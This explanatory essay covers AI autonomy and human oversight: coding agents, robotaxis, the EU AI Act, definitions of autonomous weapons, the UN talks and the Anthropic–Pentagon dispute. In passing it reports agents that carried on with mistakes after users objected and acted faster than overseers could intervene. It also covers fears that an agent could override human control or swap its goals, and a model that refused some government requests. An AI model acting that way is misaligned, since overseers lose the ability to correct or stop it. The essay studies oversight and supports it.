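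An agent that secured its own server would depend on a cloud provider for hosting instead of on its original operator. The provider could then stop it by closing the account, and the operator might no longer be able to. Listing what a system depends on doesn't establish who can shut it down, but it shows where to look.

### People depend on infrastructure too

A human taxi driver needs fuel, roads, a licence and usually a telephone, and nobody concludes from this that she isn't driving. During the blackout, human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights, and the city advised residents to stay at home. If dependence on infrastructure ruled out autonomy, no person would be autonomous, so it seems unfair to hold that dependence against a machine.

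The objection is correct about infrastructure in general. A car that needs electricity can still drive itself, just as a person who needs food can still drive. The objection is weaker for remote advice, because answering questions such as whether it is safe to enter a junction is part of driving. A human driver who had to phone someone for permission to proceed when the traffic lights were out would seem less independent than one who only had to stop for petrol.

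People also rely on the judgement of others in their work, though, and the law sometimes requires it. An airline pilot needs clearance from air traffic control to land, but the pilot is still the one flying the plane. Aurora similarly compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end and Waymo's remote agents don't monitor its cars.

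A better comparison is what each of them does when the help stops. A pilot who loses radio contact follows a set procedure and usually lands at an airport. A trucker who can't reach the dispatcher will probably still deliver the load, perhaps by a worse route. An Aurora truck that gets no answer to a request for help may stop at the side of the road. All three depend on someone else's advice, but the pilot and the trucker can generally finish the job without it.

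Robotaxis in a fleet share dependencies that separate human drivers don't. When traffic lights fail, each human driver decides how to cross the junction, sometimes badly, without having to wait for other drivers to decide. Cars that run the same software may all request help from remote staff at once and end up in the same queue. A city that wants to know how its robotaxis will behave in an emergency therefore has to test the whole fleet at once, because a single car with a remote agent to itself would cross the junction in seconds.

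## Checking who can still approve, stop or change it

The model provider for the software company's coding agent can stop the agent by closing the company's account. That power is a form of oversight, the standing ability of a person or body to approve, watch, stop, correct or withdraw a machine. The provider may hold this power for years without using it, so counting interventions would miss it. To find out who oversees the agent, the company has to ask what each party could do, when they could do it, and whether it would work.

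### When people can step in

Different kinds of oversight take effect at different times:

1. Before the task, somebody sets limits, such as which files the agent may open or how much it may spend.
2. Before each step, somebody approves or refuses it.
3. During the work, somebody watches and can veto a step or take over.
4. At any point, somebody can stop the machine altogether.
5. Afterwards, somebody audits the work, corrects the result or the machine, or withdraws the machine from use.

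Limits work even when nobody is watching, but they cover only what somebody thought of in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions that an agent designed to be flexible could take. For example, an agent forbidden to delete files could still erase their contents.

A person who approves each step catches some of what the limits miss, but sees only one step at a time. An agent might read a list of customers and, an hour later, send a file to an outside address. Each step could look harmless to someone who had forgotten the other.

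A veto is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose an alert takes a minute to reach an engineer, and she needs four more to understand it. She can halt a repair that takes an hour, but not a command that erases a database in ten seconds. In some of the incidents collected in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could react.

Stopping the machine is cruder than a veto because it ends the good work along with the bad, and it can do damage. An agent stopped while moving records between two databases may leave half of them in each. The control also has to work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes other incidents in which agents carried on with a mistake after their users objected, so an agent can be more independent in practice than people permit.

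Checking afterwards needs the least attention and suits work that somebody can undo. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. That argument is convincing for payments and emails, which are hard to take back, but less so for a bug fix that waits in a queue until morning, because a reviewer loses little by looking at it then.

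### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe oversight by saying whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, the cycle in which a machine takes in information, decides and acts. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, call being in the loop "participatory oversight" and being on it "supervisory oversight".

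Suppose an AI agent adjusts a hospital patient's medication. A doctor who approves every dose is in the loop. If the agent changes doses by itself while she watches a screen and can cancel any change, she is on the loop. If she only reads the chart the next morning, she is out of the loop.

Even then, the hospital may have set a maximum dose, a nurse may be able to unplug the pump, and the doctor can change the settings after reading the chart. "Out of the loop" therefore means that nobody approves or watches individual steps, not that there is no oversight.

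A person can also be in the loop for one function and out of it for another. The software company's programmers approve finished fixes but not individual edits, so they are in the loop for release but not for editing.

Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" differently, to describe people who have lost track of what a system is doing and would struggle to take over. The safety driver in Tempe was out of the loop in this sense, even though her job was to be on the loop. When a company says it keeps a human on the loop, somebody still has to check whether that person is paying attention.

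### An agent left to run overnight

Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to fix 20 bugs at six in the evening and goes home. She is the user. The operator is her company's systems team, which runs the agent and controls its accounts. The developer is a separate firm that trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The regulator is the public authority, if any, with powers over this kind of software.

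| Power | User | Operator | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Chooses the bugs and says what to leave alone | Sets file access and a spending cap | Trains the model to refuse some requests | Can set rules where the law allows |
| Approving each step | None overnight; approves finished fixes in the morning | Could require it, but hasn't | None | None |
| Watching with a veto | None while asleep | An engineer on call gets alerts | Automatic filters can block a response | None |
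| Stopping it | Only if she wakes up and logs in | Can end the program or cancel its login | Can cut off the account or the model | Could order it, probably too late for that night |
| Auditing and correcting | Reads the changes and reverses bad ones | Keeps logs and changes settings | Can alter the model for every customer | Can demand records or changes where the law allows |
| Withdrawing it | Can stop giving it work | Can remove it from the company | Can retire the model | Can restrict or ban it where the law allows |

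All night, the agent chooses files, writes code and decides when a repair is finished, independently of the programmer. But the developer completely controls whether the agent's model runs and how it behaves, and could cut the agent off during the night or replace the model with one that works differently. So it is true both that the agent worked autonomously from the programmer all night and that its model stayed under the developer's control.

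If the company had downloaded a model and run it on its own machines, the developer's column would be very different. The developer would still have shaped the model through training, but could no longer stop, correct or withdraw that copy. The agent might fix the same bugs in the same way, and a record of the night's work would look much the same either way.

A table like this shows what people believe they can do. To test whether they can do it, the company could hold a drill in which the engineer on call has to stop the agent at three in the morning, and time how long it takes. The drill could also reveal problems such as an expired login before there is a real emergency.

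### Whether an unused power counts

Between six in the evening and the next morning, nobody used any of the powers in the table. Philosophers disagree about whether such unused powers make someone or something less autonomous.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies an agent by whether anyone holds a mandate over it. A mandate records what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is delegated, and one without a mandate is autonomous, regardless of who owns it or where its goals came from. A coding agent doing a task for a programmer is therefore delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. Even a car commonly called autonomous is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

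On this account, a system is not autonomous if a party retains authority over it, meaning that the party is still entitled to direct how the system pursues its goals, even if the party never does so. The power to switch the agent off doesn't count as retained authority. Ferreira treats that power as part of ownership because it determines whether the agent runs, whereas a mandate determines what the agent is entitled to do.

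The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of political freedom leaves less room for this exception. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, in which people are unfree if they live under somebody else's unchecked power, even if that person never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that the slave will probably do what suits the master because he expects the master to step in if he doesn't, so the master controls him without having to act.

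Suppose a warehouse owner permanently gives a sorting robot its goals, gives up any right to redirect it and keeps only the off switch. The robot is autonomous by Ferreira's definition, but if Pettit's reasoning applies to machines, it is not independent of the owner, who can end its work for any reason or none.

The exception for the switch is weaker than it looks. If the owner switches the robot off whenever it reaches for a blue parcel, only the other parcels get sorted, so she is directing its work using only the switch. If the robot could understand a threat and preferred to keep running, she could direct it just by threatening to switch it off. Ferreira could reply that an owner who behaves like this has taken back authority over the robot. That seems right, but it makes the robot's autonomy depend on what the owner is free to do with the switch, which is close to Pettit's view.

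Pettit's argument applies only partly to machines, though. A slave anticipates his master's displeasure, while the coding agent probably works the same way whether or not an engineer is on call. But training can have a similar effect. If a developer retrains a model each time it does something unwelcome, later versions will probably do so less often, and the developer will rarely need to step in. Few interventions can therefore be a sign of thorough control.

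Ian Carter, a critic of Pettit, defends the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. He argues that somebody's power over you reduces your freedom only as much as they are likely to use it. By that standard, an operator who overrides one decision in a thousand takes away much less of an agent's independence than one who overrides half of them, even if both have the same controls. Pettit holds that unchecked power reduces freedom even when it is unlikely to be used.

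Pettit and Ferreira also disagree about whose power matters. A hacker with a secret way into the robot could redirect it but has no right to. Ferreira's definition excludes her because a mandate is an authorisation, and she has none. Pettit's concern would apply most to the hacker, since nothing checks her power, and much less to a regulator whom the law forces to act for good public reasons.

Outside control doesn't always undo a machine's control over itself either. Michael Wheeler, in a handbook chapter also called *Autonomy*, explains a machine's autonomy as self-control, which comes in degrees. He adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that someone can control a self-controlling thing by arranging the circumstances it responds to. For example, a road worker can make a robotaxi change lanes by putting out cones, but the car still steers itself.

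The clearest description of the coding agent makes two separate claims, that it fixed bugs all night without the operator's intervention and that the operator kept authority over it while it worked. A manager planning next month's staffing needs to know how much work the operator had to do, and the operator's unused powers don't affect that. Those powers matter more to someone worried about what the agent might do next, because they affect whether the operator could have redirected it.

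### Meaningful human control

Having the authority to intervene doesn't guarantee control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for meaningful human control, and neither depends on how often somebody presses a button. The term comes from the debate over weapons, but they intended the conditions to apply to other systems too, including cars.

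- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose a hotel manager sets up an agent to adjust room prices. One night a wildfire forces a nearby town to evacuate, and the agent triples the price as demand rises. The arrangement meets the tracing condition, because the manager knows how the agent works and accepts responsibility for it. But it fails the tracking condition, because the agent responds only to demand, and she would never have charged evacuees more.

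At another hotel, a similar agent lowers its prices during the fire, as the staff would want. But the manager who set it up has left, her successor doesn't know it can change prices by itself, and the engineers who built it don't know hotels use it in emergencies. This arrangement passes tracking, at least that night, but fails tracing because nobody has the necessary understanding.

These conditions allow a machine to be under meaningful control while nobody is watching it. They also imply that a more capable machine may be easier to control in this sense, because it can respond to more of the reasons its users care about. For example, if a pricing agent can recognise an evacuation, it needs more independence than one that follows a fixed formula, but it may be under better control.

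The tracking condition is harder to apply when people have conflicting reasons. If the hotel's owner wants the highest possible price and the manager wants to help evacuees, the agent can't follow both. Saying that the agent should respond to the "relevant" reasons doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant.

### Whether overseers notice mistakes

Human approval achieves little if the person approving can't see what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this in a laboratory with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

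Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes before handing the work over.

They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but often did the wrong thing. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it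 meant.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegate work to AI agents were not clearly better at catching the mistakes, which is a reason not to treat heavy use as a qualification for overseeing agents.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because the 11 cases came from just six people.

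The 39% average applies to this set of tasks, not to human oversight in general. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so different tasks could have produced a very different average. The researchers also planted the defects, and two-thirds of the tasks contained one. A good agent makes mistakes less often, which probably makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert. On the other hand, professional programmers reviewing their own company's software usually know it better and have more to lose.

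Showing people more information may not make their oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains this as some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. It doesn't specify which humans or which functions, and "some" may be very little. A spam filter can meet this part of the definition as easily as a coding agent can, so a buyer can't use it to judge how much supervision a product needs.

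Article 14 concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The companies that make them must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
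- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. A high-risk system can therefore have a good deal of independence if the oversight is strong enough, and a person doesn't generally have to approve every step.

Awareness of over-reliance may not help much by itself, since Dissanayake's participants knew the checks were limited and still missed most silent defects. The duties on companies that use high-risk systems may matter more. These duties include providing competent human oversight, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), and the difference between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that competence is important.

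For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 goes further. With some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests if some mistakes are much harder to see than others. Suppose that half of a system's mistakes are as hard to catch as the hardest task in Dissanayake's study (8%) and half are as easy as the easiest (75%). One reviewer would miss 58.5% on average. If every mistake were equally hard, two independent reviewers would both miss about 34% of them (0.585²). But because both are likely to miss the hard ones, the true figure is:

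(0.92² + 0.25²) ÷ 2 ≈ 45%

The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025.

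An agent that only fixes bugs in ordinary software probably wouldn't be high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't cover it even after those dates. The company would then have to decide for itself how much oversight the agent needs.

### The case against fully autonomous AI

In three papers from 2025, researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI, but they mean different things by "fully".

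*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". It ranks agents on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use tools, and at the fourth, it controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users give up control, and that an agent free to run any code might override human control altogether. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

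Their scale and their definition classify the software company's agent differently. It is at the top of the scale because it writes and runs new code all night, but it doesn't meet the definition because it works within limits the company has set. A ban based on the scale would cover many coding agents already in use, while one based on the definition would cover only agents that have no effective limits, for which the argument about overriding human control is strongest.

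Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, call AI fully autonomous only if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They mainly fear that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. Since their definition already includes the lack of responsible oversight, their conclusion is close to saying that AI needs responsible oversight, which few people would deny. They also say that weapons able only to adapt to their surroundings would be enough of a threat without oversight. Their argument therefore seems to depend mostly on the missing oversight and little on whether the machine invents its own goals.

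*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a fully autonomous system as one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't think this is a desirable goal, because the people the system works for lose control of it. But they allow an exception if the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as people intend.

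A program in a sealed simulation might invent games and write code to play them, with nobody supervising. Adewumi and colleagues would have to oppose it because it sets its own objectives without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might accept it because it can't affect anything outside the simulation. Mitchell and colleagues might not call it fully autonomous, because the simulation constrains what its code can do.

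The concern in all three papers is independence from human control. A company could build an agent that needs electricity but can run any code on the open internet with nobody able to stop it. One objection is that every system depends on something, so none is fully autonomous and there is nothing to ban. Adewumi and colleagues themselves call autonomy a relative term. The objection is correct if "fully" means independent of everything, for every function, in all conditions, but the three papers don't need such a machine to exist.

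A more serious problem is that a company can satisfy a ban on full autonomy with little control over its agent. It could call the agent semi-autonomous because an employee approves every release. If she caught silent defects as often as the participants in Dissanayake's study did, about six in ten would still reach customers. Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy, which is a good reason to test how well the remaining controls work, even in agents far below the top of the scale.

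## Autonomous weapons: applying the test where a legal line depends on it

A government that agrees to restrict autonomous weapons has to know which of its weapons the rule covers, and that depends on how the rule defines "autonomous". People build, load and switch on every weapon, so a rule about weapons with no human involvement would cover nothing. A workable rule has to specify which people must be absent, from which part of the attack, and at what moment. A complete claim that a machine is autonomous specifies these three things, among others, and governments specify them differently.

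### Five definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. An "operator-supervised" weapon, which an operator can watch and stop, is still autonomous because it would attack if she did nothing.

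Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself, as long as a person chooses the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so an officer who sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of that model has left the selection to the weapon.

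This text may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, focuses on the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, group its definition with the American one as the "standard view". On this view, a weapon is autonomous if it can perform those functions without human input, oversight or intervention at the time. But the American definition refers to the operator, while the ICRC is concerned with humans in general. If an analyst at headquarters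 approved each target but didn't operate the weapon, the American definition, read literally, could still count the weapon as autonomous.

The third definition, of lethal autonomous weapons, comes from a 2026 text by a group of government experts who meet under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, such a weapon can identify, select and engage a target without help from a human operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood call this an agreed definition, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that international forums have none. The experts' wording is agreed only in a weak sense, because it is not part of any treaty.

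In a draft dated 3 November 2026, Lundgren and Wood propose defining an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes attack dogs and human soldiers, who also select and engage targets without further intervention. The condition about working properly means that a broken weapon still meets the definition, so the rules still apply to it.

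A commander may choose the area, the type of target and a time limit before launch. Those choices are human input, but they are made too early to be "contemporaneous", so the weapon can still be autonomous.

Lundgren and Wood intend this only as a base, to which a lawyer or engineer adds whatever the purpose requires, such as the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, and whether the weapon is meant for people or objects. They suggest taking the functions from a military list of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target somebody has already identified than about one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person.

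Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions in 2022 and offered a more demanding one. Under their definition, an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment. Its users must deploy it to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack the target without the intervention of "another agent". The other agent could presumably be a program. The word "or" makes this last condition loose, because a homing missile that attacks a target chosen by an officer could meet it, although the American directive would normally call the missile semi-autonomous.

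| Definition | Function | Whose absence counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Selecting and engaging targets | The operator | After activation |
| ICRC | Selecting and engaging targets | Any human | During those functions |
| UN expert group | Identifying, selecting and engaging, with loss of life | A human operating the system | By implication, during the attack |
| Lundgren and Wood | Identifying, selecting and engaging | Any human giving input | After activation, during those functions |
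| Taddeo and Blanchard | Identifying, selecting or attacking, by an agent that changes its own states | Any other agent | By implication, after deployment |

### A landmine, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

The differences between the definitions become clear when they are applied to three weapons. The first is an anti-personnel mine that explodes when somebody steps on it. The second is a warship's close-in defence gun, which uses radar to find incoming missiles and, in automatic mode, fires at them while an officer watches and can stop it. The third is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its operator has set it to destroy any tank of a certain model.

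An older British definition also belongs in the comparison because it gives such different results. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". That requirement concerns what the system can do, not whether a person is absent. The ministry has since replaced this definition with a less strict one.

The verdicts in the table follow from the wording, and a government's lawyers might read some of it differently.

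| Definition | Landmine | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Arguably yes, but the directive doesn't apply to mines | Yes, operator-supervised | Yes |
| ICRC | Yes, on Lundgren and Wood's reading | Yes | Yes |
| UN expert group | Yes, if a pressure plate can "identify" | Only if accidental deaths count | Yes |
| Lundgren and Wood | Yes, if a pressure plate can "identify" | Yes | Yes |
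| Taddeo and Blanchard | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| British ministry, 2017 | No | No | No |

The disagreement over the mine is about what it means to select a target. A mine may explode decades after soldiers lay it, with nobody intervening in between, so it is about as independent of its operators as a weapon can be. But it responds to weight and can't tell a soldier from a child. It selects a target if selecting means only setting off an attack on one thing and not another, but not if the weapon must first recognise what the thing is. If recognition is required, the verb "identify", which two of the definitions add, could exclude the mine. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition probably excludes it before the question of selection arises, because it is hard to call a pressure plate an agent pursuing a goal.

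The US Department of Defense's directive excludes mines in another way, by listing them among the things to which it doesn't apply. An American official could accept that a mine meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and still have no duty under the directive to review it. Other treaties already deal with mines, which gives governments a reason to treat them separately from autonomous weapons.

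Under the standard view, the gun is autonomous even with the officer present, because the test is what it *can* do without her. Under British law on self-driving vehicles, by contrast, a car isn't travelling autonomously while somebody monitors it with a view to immediate intervention, so an officer supervising a car in the same way would make it non-autonomous. None of these definitions measures whether she could stop the gun in time, which is a matter of meaningful human control.

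The UN experts' wording raises a different problem. It leaves unclear whether the gun counts as lethal, because the gun's targets are missiles with nobody inside. Lundgren and Wood point out that debris from an intercepted missile can fall on an inhabited area, so a weapon built only to destroy objects is still "capable of" an engagement that kills someone. On that reading, the gun is a lethal autonomous weapon. If the experts meant only weapons designed to kill, it isn't, unless it is also meant to fire at crewed aircraft. Lundgren and Wood recommend the phrase "designed to be lethal", which would remove most of the doubt.

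They would be less willing to accept that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition covers the gun. They argue that a weapon meeting the definition could alter itself unpredictably, that nobody could test such a weapon adequately, and that using it would break the laws of war, so the definition decides the debate in advance. But this seems to misread the definition. Taddeo and Blanchard write that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules, so this ability is optional. Changing an internal state can be much simpler than changing rules. A gun does it when it switches from searching to tracking, and engineers can test that switch.

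The loitering munition produces the least disagreement, but only because of how its operator used it. Suppose she instead watches its video, picks one tank and lets the munition steer itself into the tank. Under the American directive, the munition would then be semi-autonomous. Lundgren and Wood's definition also excludes this use, because a person selected the target. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition might still cover it, because the munition carries out the attack alone.

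A harder case lies between these two. The operator picks a tank and launches the munition, which flies for ten minutes before switching on its sensor to look for the tank. The Department of Defense treats "fire and forget" weapons of this kind as semi-autonomous if their users' tactics "maximize the probability" that the sensor will detect only the chosen targets. That is easy in an empty desert. On a road crowded with tanks of the same model, the munition may well attack a different one, and then it is hard to say that the operator selected it. The machine is identical in both places, so a list of autonomous weapons by model name would misclassify it in one of them.

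Lundgren and Wood want definitions to depend on a weapon's design rather than the purpose of a mission. They object that under Taddeo and Blanchard's wording, a missile-armed drone on a reconnaissance flight isn't an autonomous weapon until someone switches it to attack. This is a good objection when drafting a treaty, because inspectors can examine a drone more easily than a commander's intentions. The example of the munition on the crowded road suggests that a rule also needs to limit where and how forces use a weapon.

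### Why governments want narrow or broad definitions

Under the strict British definition of 2017, the Ministry of Defence could state in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think the wording was probably chosen to make that possible. They say Canada has also discussed autonomous weapons in terms that imply a high degree of agency.

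Governments have better reasons for a narrow definition too. The standard view covers missile interceptors and missiles that home in on enemy radar, both of which many forces have used for decades. If a treaty banned everything the standard view covers, a navy would lose its defence against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to choose each target. A narrow definition avoids this and lets negotiators concentrate on the weapons they find most alarming, such as those that could rewrite their own programming during a battle.

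The British definition is too narrow to base a ban on, because a weapon can be dangerous without understanding its orders. A munition that attacks anything warm might be worse than one that understands its commander's intentions, but a ban on weapons with understanding would not cover the heat-seeking munition.

The ICRC has another reason to define autonomous weapons broadly. It asks states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). To restrict the ship's gun without banning it, a treaty needs a definition that includes it. Two governments could agree about which weapons are autonomous and still disagree about which are unpredictable.

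The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but opposed the approach to binding rules that most treaty supporters wanted. These positions are compatible because the label has few consequences under the Department of Defense directive, which doesn't ban anything. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The ship's gun doesn't need the review because it is operator-supervised, attacks objects rather than people, and defends a ship with people aboard against sudden or mass attacks.

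Some people who want more autonomous weapons also favour a broader definition of them. CSIS reports that a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one small drone takes three to six people, and argues that only software can reduce this number. It wants the directive to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and commands drones, as well as the drones.

That is a dispute over which system the claim is about. If a program picks a target and sends a drone to hit it, a reviewer who looks only at the drone will find that its target came from outside the drone. The reviewer has to include the program to see that no person chose the target. CSIS is right about this, but it also suggests covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

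Broad definitions cause other problems. Lundgren and Wood imagine a military chatbot that picks out foreign social-media users and posts messages tailored to them. Because it selects and engages targets, a literal reading of the standard view puts it in the same category as an armed drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the American definitions instead of replacing them. It warns that people already confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces use them.

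Whether autonomous weapons exist depends on the definition. By the American definition, they have existed for decades. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy on a drone, but in the next sentence it describes the V2U, a Russian drone, as fully autonomous. Both statements could be true if "fully autonomous" means choosing and attacking a target without human help and "end-to-end" also includes planning the mission. CSIS doesn't explain the difference, so someone could quote either sentence to a parliament without the other.

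### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but the conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews, the expert group can make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

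António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Activists quoted in WFTV's Associated Press report, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing such weapons.

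The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single opponent can block an agreement. A call for negotiations had won support from 163 states in October in a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto. Supporters could try to write a treaty outside Geneva, as other governments did with landmines in the 1990s, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners from Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". All three reactions are reasonable, because the countries have committed to producing a text but not to obeying it.

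Because negotiators need consensus, the definition will probably be shaped by what each state is willing to give up. A state that won't give up its ship's guns can accept strict rules with a narrow definition, or lenient rules with a broad one, but not strict rules with a broad definition. The experts' phrase about loss of life may be attractive because governments that want to protect their missile defences can read it as excluding those systems, while others can read it as including them. That ambiguity helps negotiators agree, but it would leave a commander unsure whether the treaty applied to her ship.

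### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public argument over autonomous weapons in 2026 was about a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic allowed the American military to use its model Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes".

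PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued today's leading models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The American directive also concerns selecting and engaging targets, but "human involvement" is vaguer than the directive's "intervention by an operator". Suppose the navy wanted Claude to decide which incoming drones a ship's gun should shoot, with an officer able to cancel any shot. The directive would class this as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Anthropic's limit might permit it because a human is involved, or forbid it because the gun would fire even if the officer did nothing. The two sides would have to settle which reading applies before anyone could say whether the navy had broken the contract.

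The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the supplier setting the limit at all, so the case didn't depend on a definition. Its officials argued that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

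Accounts of the dispute use different words for the forbidden weapons. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) refers to "autonomous weapons", while the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says Anthropic was concerned about "autonomous armed drones". The court's majority, as PJ Media quotes it, wrote of "lethal autonomous warfare". A ship's gun can be an autonomous weapon but is not a drone, and planning software might be part of autonomous warfare without being a weapon.

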